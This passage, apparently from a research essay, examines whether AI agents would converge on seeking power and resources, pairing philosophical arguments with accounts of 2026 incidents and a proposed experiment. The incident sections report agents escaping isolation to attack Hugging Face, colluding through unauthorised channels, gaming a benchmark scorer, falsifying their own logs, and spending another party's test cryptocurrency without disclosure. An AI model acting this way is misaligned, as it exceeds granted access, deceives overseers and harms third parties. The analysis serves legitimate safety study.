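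If all three uses were equally likely without the agent's help, either option would improve every agent's prospects. Influence and money are both useful for every goal here, but agents with different goals rank them differently. Rawls had the same difficulty when he needed an index that combined income and power. Tarsney attributes the different rankings to how easily an agent is pleased. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes worthless mainly wants a better chance at the few good ones.

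### Desires that chance picks independently

Gallow picks goals differently and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who scores every complete history of the world, including her own actions in it, by how much she likes it. He assumes that every history has the same expected score, that a score is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and that knowing some scores doesn't help us predict the others.

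Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, such as earning a fortune and standing in a field. The two lead to different histories, and the way her desires are randomly chosen does not make the histories with the fortune better on average.

When Sia, Gallow's hypothetical agent with unknown goals, has three or more options, some are slightly more likely than others to be her favourite. If an option could lead to many histories, its value is an average over all of them, and averages tend to fall near the middle. An option with a predictable result is more often very good or very bad, so it is more often the best. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances for three options are 38%, 33% and 29%. He sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally makes the future more predictable. Improving her own mind or technology may make it less predictable,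 which would make Sia slightly less likely to choose to do so.

Sia also tends to keep her options open. If she can take one prize today or choose among nine others tomorrow, today's prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being her favorite, so she waits nine times in ten. Collecting money also keeps options open, but Gallow shows that keeping options open doesn't always mean collecting money. Suppose that Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If she sticks to the plan she makes at the start, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because most of the possible plans begin with playing.

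Gallow and Tarsney disagree largely because they count outcomes differently. In the mountaintop example, an observatory is the same outcome whether or not the agent first spent a year earning money, so money can only add to the outcomes the agent can bring about. In Gallow's version, an observatory after a year of earning and an observatory without one belong to different histories, and Sia may love one and hate the other. The outcomes she can reach with the money are all different from those she can reach without it, so Tarsney's argument doesn't apply. Gallow defends his choice by pointing out that real agents can care about how they get what they want. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi, for instance, might prefer not to take time off to gather resources.

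When Gallow posted a draft on LessWrong, a commenter described a world where an agent can improve its technology early and make bigger changes later, and expected most randomly chosen goals to favour doing so. Gallow replied that more plans begin by gaining power than not, but that their results are less predictable, and he had no idea which of these opposing biases would be stronger. The commenter then adjusted the example to remove both biases, and objected that Gallow's main result compares complete plans, while instrumental convergence is mostly about first moves. Sia's prizes illustrate the difference. Today's prize is as likely to be better than any particular later prize as it is to be worse, yet she nearly always begins by waiting. Similarly, nearly all the best plans might begin with improving technology, even though no such plan is more likely than not to be better than any particular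 rival.

A more basic objection to the assumption that Sia's likes are independent is that anyone who likes a world with thirty telescopes will probably also like a world with thirty-one. Suppose there are twenty telescopes in the world, and Sia can change the number by one immediately, to 19 or 21. If she spends a year earning money first, she can change it by ten, to 10 or 30.

| How Sia feels about telescopes | How often she earns money first |
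|---|---|
| Her likes for 10, 19, 21 and 30 are independent | Half the time |
| She wants as many as possible, or as few as possible | Always, unless she minds the wait |
| She wants the number to stay close to 20 | Never |

If Sia's desires about different worlds are independent, the size of a change has no bearing on how much she is likely to value it. If she values similar worlds similarly, the ability to make big changes can matter a great deal, and the kind of similarity determines whether it makes resources more or less desirable to her. Gallow's result therefore doesn't show that agents with more ordinary desires would be neutral about resources, but the objection doesn't show that they would want them either.

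Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a related objection to the power-seeking theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues, which count how many ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. This count suggests that most agents would avoid being shut down, because shutdown is a single state with no way out. Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same count suggests that most agents would go there and stay. The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly, but making this reply means giving up counting states as a way to predict what agents will do.

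When critics objected to his assumptions, Gallow asked what they would use instead. He had chosen what seemed to him the most natural way to represent complete ignorance, given Bostrom's claim that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. His question is fair, and the best answer so far is probably the goals that training actually produces, which nobody can work out from a theorem. Gallow concludes that the subject needs careful empirical work on what, if anything, future AI systems are likely to want.

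### Helping a goal and pursuing it

Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines. One is that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and the other is that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Thorstad is sure that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

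Gallow draws the same distinction by pointing to what an agent must give up to get a resource. Thorstad's example shows that this can include progress on the agent's other goals. Suppose a telescope builder values a finished telescope at 100 points and values the village below its site keeping its electricity at 40. Taking the village's power would raise its chance of finishing from 50% to 80%, which is worth 30 points, so it leaves the village alone. It would still buy the same amount of power from a utility if the price were worth less than 30 points to it. A builder that cared nothing for the village would take the village's power. The electricity is equally useful to both builders, so a theorem about its usefulness would apply equally to both.

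Thorstad also distinguishes pursuing something from going to any length to get it. Most people try to earn some money, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to control the world. In his view, anyone arguing that AI agents would permanently disempower humanity has to show that many of them would pursue power to that degree. He argues that neither the theorems nor the leading informal arguments show this.

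Tarsney allows for agents that dislike power-seeking in itself. If such a dislike could be arbitrarily strong, no resource would be certain to attract every agent. He still suspects that more agents would seek power than avoid it, since an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than a fondness for it. This reasoning depends on the observer's ignorance. If developers have had some success in training an agent to avoid gathering power, the observer has a reason to expect the aversion.

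### Agents close to absolute power

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that have a good chance of absolute power, by which he means the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goal, an agent with absolute power over the mountaintop could do at least as well as it would with either the veto or the backing, so it wouldn't need to choose between them. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, since a small change in the odds an agent can achieve makes only a small difference to how well it does.

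How much risk an agent would accept still depends on its goal. Suppose that a risky plan, if it succeeded, would give the agent a 99% chance of bringing about whichever use of the mountaintop it wanted, and that failure would mean its worst outcome. The agent that wants only the observatory has a 60% chance of getting it by using the backing, so it would accept a risk of failure of up to about 39%. The agent that dreads the data centre is already safe with the veto, so it would accept no risk.

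Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents, unless their prospects are already very good or seeking it would require them to give up a great deal. But in a world like today's, with many powerful people and organisations, even the most powerful individuals have no realistic chance of absolute power. Trying to become more powerful also usually brings large risks and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. In such a world, he thinks, the usefulness of power for most goals may reveal relatively little about what AI agents will do.

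## What AI agents have acquired in tests and incidents

AI developers have recently described several cases in which agents acquired things nobody had asked them to acquire. These cases give evidence of what trained systems pursue in practice, which theorems about randomly chosen goals don't. The agents mostly sought information, access to computers and help from one another. Money was involved in one case and possibly a second.

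### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let a small outside team study the records. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, draws on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and thought.

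ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken through the specified flaw. Agents with an impossible task began looking for ways to cheat, and within hours they could produce the correct string for any task without breaking in. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had got the string. So they set out to learn how that program worked, hoping to find clues at Hugging Face.

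Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass, but METR judged that their main motive was to understand the scorer. Many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been of little use.

METR had an AI model tag the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

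| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

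When the model chose one main reason for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check the tags closely, and it warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want other agents' records for clues about the scorer. The tagging model was GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of it had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Tagging errors probably don't explain the gap between 97 and 66, but they could explain the smaller differences in the table.

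Knowing how ExploitGym's scorer works would not help an agent trying to prove theorems or build a telescope. But the ExploitGym agents had many different programs to break into and all expected the same scorer, so an observer who saw only those agents might have mistaken this knowledge for an all-purpose resource. Mining chips were similar, since they were useful to any owner as long as mining was profitable.

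The knowledge turned out to be worthless even to the agents that sought it. They spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI hadn't set up, and an agent that submitted the string would have passed.

### General means gathered on the way

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems. According to METR, they also used a cloud computer that somebody else had rented, built tools for sharing files, and by 13 July had administrator access to the system that supplied their software packages.

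These resources are general enough that a theorem prover could use all of them, but the agents tended to value them for what they revealed about the scorer. One agent, which coordinated much of the cheating research, hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the programs in the benchmark. It had other agents look for a link and seemed to lose interest in the attack when they found none, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time. An agent gathering resources for any future purpose would have had reason to keep access to a large company's servers even if they were unrelated to the test.

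The agents also worked on ways to falsify the record of their own actions. At least a fifth of those METR studied showed clear interest in this, and about 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries. As far as METR could tell, these were all small trials. The ability to hide past actions would help with many goals, but in every case METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

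Some of the agents' behaviour looks more like gathering resources for no particular purpose. METR found that agents often joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, broadly hoping to find something interesting to share. One of the main coordinators reasoned that it had a large budget left and could help the wider group.

An agent's remaining budget seems to have affected what it did, as we would expect from the turnpike argument. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more time. Agents near the end of their budgets often ran experiments that could ruin their own chances. But other agents had recruited them because they had little left to lose, so the pattern is evidence of a division of labour at least as much as of agents each planning for its own future.

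At least one agent decided that collecting information useful to the group was not worth the risk to its own result. It was planning to interfere with the scorer as it finished its task, which might have shown the other agents whether the trick worked. It put the chance that this would help at under 5% and the risk to its own result at perhaps more than 20%, and it dropped the plan minutes before submitting.

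### Help from other agents

The agents gathered influence more successfully than any other candidate resource. The coordinator that stopped pursuing Hugging Face sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point received work traceable to that coordinator.

This influence took little effort to gain, probably because the agents had so much in common. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and all were trying to get past the same scorer. The telescope builder would presumably have gained much less influence if it had asked on the board for help with glass.

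Some of the helping is hard to explain as a means to the helper's own goal. Several agents left behind devices that would report on the scorer after the agents' own runs had ended. METR paraphrases one agent as reasoning that its device "helps the board, but doesn't help me". Omohundro's chess robot gathers money because money will help it win at chess, but these agents were collecting information that would arrive when they could no longer use it. They either cared about the other agents' success as well as their own or were following a habit. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the models had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

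### A wallet that belonged to someone else

On 26 June 2026, a model that OpenAI was training was assigned to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and install it on Sepolia, a test network for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The network charges a small fee in its own test currency, and OpenAI had given the model none. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that the model found a wallet that wasn't its own, used it to pay the fee, and didn't disclose where the payment had come from.

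Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* adds that the model had first tried to get free test tokens, and that its reasoning considered whether using the wallet was ethical. It concluded that the funds were effectively abandoned and had no value. OpenAI has not published the amount, but neither account reports the model taking more than the required fee.

Money looks like the most general candidate, but this agent wanted it for a single payment. Test ether is also not quite money, because it has no market price and can only pay for things on the practice network. A stock of it would be no use to the theorem prover or the telescope builder. The model's behaviour fits Bostrom's claim that an agent will pursue what its goal requires, but it shows no sign of a wish to accumulate.

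### The processors that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a report from a team backed by the Chinese company Alibaba, is often cited as a case of an agent seeking money in general. It describes how the team built ROME, a model that writes and runs software. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the team's logs showed that the alerts coincided with episodes in which an agent was running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside computer, and the team also found that processors meant for training had been mining cryptocurrency. The instructions didn't call for any of this, and the tasks didn't need it.

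*Let It Flow* calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training that rewards an agent for completing tasks with tools. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked it to the old warning that AI systems will have convergent instrumental goals. But *Let It Flow* quotes none of the agent's reasoning about the mining, and does not say how much the mining earned or where the coins went. It is also unclear which model was responsible, because the account appears in a section about training examples, which several models helped to produce.

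Others have proposed explanations in which the agent had no interest in money. A commenter replying to the LessWrong user sfv suspected that the agent had installed a malicious software package. The commenter argued that the connection to an outside computer would be almost useless to an agent already running inside Alibaba's cloud, but very useful to a human intruder. According to a later statement attributed to Alibaba, a model that was supposed to investigate unusual processor activity had simulated a miner in order to have something suspicious to investigate. That seems hard to reconcile with *Let It Flow*, which describes processors actually being diverted from real work.

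The agent may have mined coins to spend on whatever it did next, which would make this the clearest known case of an AI agent turning one general resource into another. It may instead have been acting out a security exercise, with the mining as part of the act. The published evidence doesn't settle which, so the case is weak evidence either way.

| What the agents sought | Why | How general it is |
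|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how the scorer worked | To pass ExploitGym | Useful only in that benchmark |
| Solutions and other agents' records | To pass ExploitGym | Nearly all specific to the benchmark |
| Internet access, computers and administrator rights | Mostly to find and share clues about the scorer | General |
| Ability to falsify their own records | To fool the scorer | General, though they wanted it for one purpose |
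| Help from other agents | To work on cheating together | Probably limited to agents with the same problem |
| Test ether | To pay one fee | Useful only on a practice network |
| Mined cryptocurrency | Disputed | General, if the agent could keep and spend it |

Energy isn't on the list of resources that agents have acquired. Agents that run on someone else's servers don't pay for electricity, and nothing in their tasks would lead them to consider its cost.

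### Why the records can't separate goals from training

The agents at Hugging Face behaved alike, but they also had nearly the same goal, so we can't infer from the incident how agents with different goals would behave. The 700 agents also provide much less evidence than 700 independent cases would, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. If the correlation between any two agents' choices were only 0.1, they would provide about as much information as ten independent agents, since 700/(1 + 699 × 0.1) is 9.9.

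Training could have produced the similarity even if the agents' goals did not contribute to it. CyberScoop (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack. Several researchers told METR that the models had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May. An agent that starts a message board because it has done so before will do so whether its task is to prove theorems or to break into systems. OpenAI evidently thinks training is part of the problem, because its plan of action covers pretraining and reinforcement learning as well as network security.

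The instructions also gave the ExploitGym agents a reason to care how the scorer would judge them, because any route except the specified flaw would count as failure. Once the agents reached the message board, they also received requests from other agents, which METR thinks they may have taken as instructions.

Finally, the agents had days at most. In the growth models, different goals lead to the same mix during the long middle of a plan, but a plan of a few periods has no such middle. An agent with two days left may be planning well if it spends them on the immediate obstacle.

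### An experiment that could answer the question

An experimenter could put language-model agents in charge of a simulated economy with the same two recipes as the compute-and-energy example. The experimenter would tell some agents to finish with as much compute as possible and others to finish with as much energy as possible. All the agents would start with the same stocks, in the ray's proportions, and everything else would be identical too.

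The outcome to measure is the distance between the agents' mixes of resources. With two goods, this is the difference between their shares of compute. With more, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in every share, which is the fraction of one agent's stock that would have to change to match the other's. Recording only whether an agent acquires a resource would miss most of what matters. The theorem prover and the telescope builder that each divided $100 between computing and materials would have identical records, although their mixes were 60 percentage points apart.

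Because the economy is simulated, the experimenter can calculate what perfect planners would do.

| Length of the plan | Distance between the two goals' best mixes, halfway through |
|---|---|
| 2 periods | 40 points |
| 4 periods | 16 points |
| 6 periods | 6.4 points |
| 12 periods | 0.4 points |

The short plans test whether agents hold the same mix only because they share a habit. If a model tends to split everything evenly whatever its goal, its copies would hold the same mix halfway through a twelve-period plan, which would look like a goal-neutral bundle. But they would also hold the same mix halfway through a two-period plan, when the two goals require very different ones. Agents with similar mixes in the long plans and very different mixes in the short ones would be much better evidence that the technology, and not the model's habits, was setting the mix.

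Agents with different goals might also still choose very different mixes of resources in the long plans. This could be because they failed to plan ahead, and comparing each agent's mix with the calculated best mix would show whether it did.

Even two runs with the same goal will differ by chance. If an agent's share of compute varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 8 points, two runs with the same goal would differ by about 9 points on average, and two runs with goals whose best mixes differ by 6.4 points would differ by about 10. The experimenter should therefore average many runs for each goal before comparing them. About 25 runs per goal would usually be enough to detect a gap of 6.4 points. No practical number of runs would detect a gap of 0.4 points, so for long plans the aim would be to show that the gap is smaller than a margin chosen in advance, such as 5 points.

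Two goals that both concern compute and energy are the easy case for convergence. A third group of agents should want mirrors that can only be made from other mirrors, using the slow recipe. If every agent starts with a few mirrors and the plan is long, this group's best mix of resources stays about 30 points from the other groups' for most of the plan. Agents in this group that ended up with the common mix would be making a mistake, but a study that reported only how similar the agents were would count it as convergence. A fourth group should want something limited, such as 32 paperclips, and be free to stop early, because if agents can only buy things, all of them will appear to seek resources.

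An agent may not pursue the goal its instructions assign. OpenAI's agents were told to use one particular flaw, but many of them tried to get a passing mark by any route they could find. An agent told to build telescopes in a simulation might likewise focus more on whatever it thinks the experimenter is grading. Each agent's behavior in the last period is a partial check, because by then it should be using everything it has to achieve its assigned goal.

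Copies of one model with different instructions would still share all their training. Training separate copies to have different goals would test the question more directly, though the extra training might change more than the goals. Using models from several developers would also help, but perhaps only a little, because they learn from much of the same text, which presumably includes essays about AI systems that want money and computing power. The instructions should at least avoid words such as "invest", "grow" and "power", and list the goods in a random order.

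The experimenter could test whether a resource is worth its cost by raising the price of compute step by step and recording when each group stops buying. All the groups might buy some compute at a low price but stop at very different prices.

Money is easy to add to such an economy because the agents can trade at posted prices, but influence is harder. Simulated officials could decide who gets a power connection, and their willingness to help would have to depend on the agent's project, as it does with real allies. The officials would also need to run on a different developer's model. Otherwise they might help the agents because their models are related, as copies of one model did in July, and the results would reflect that relationship.
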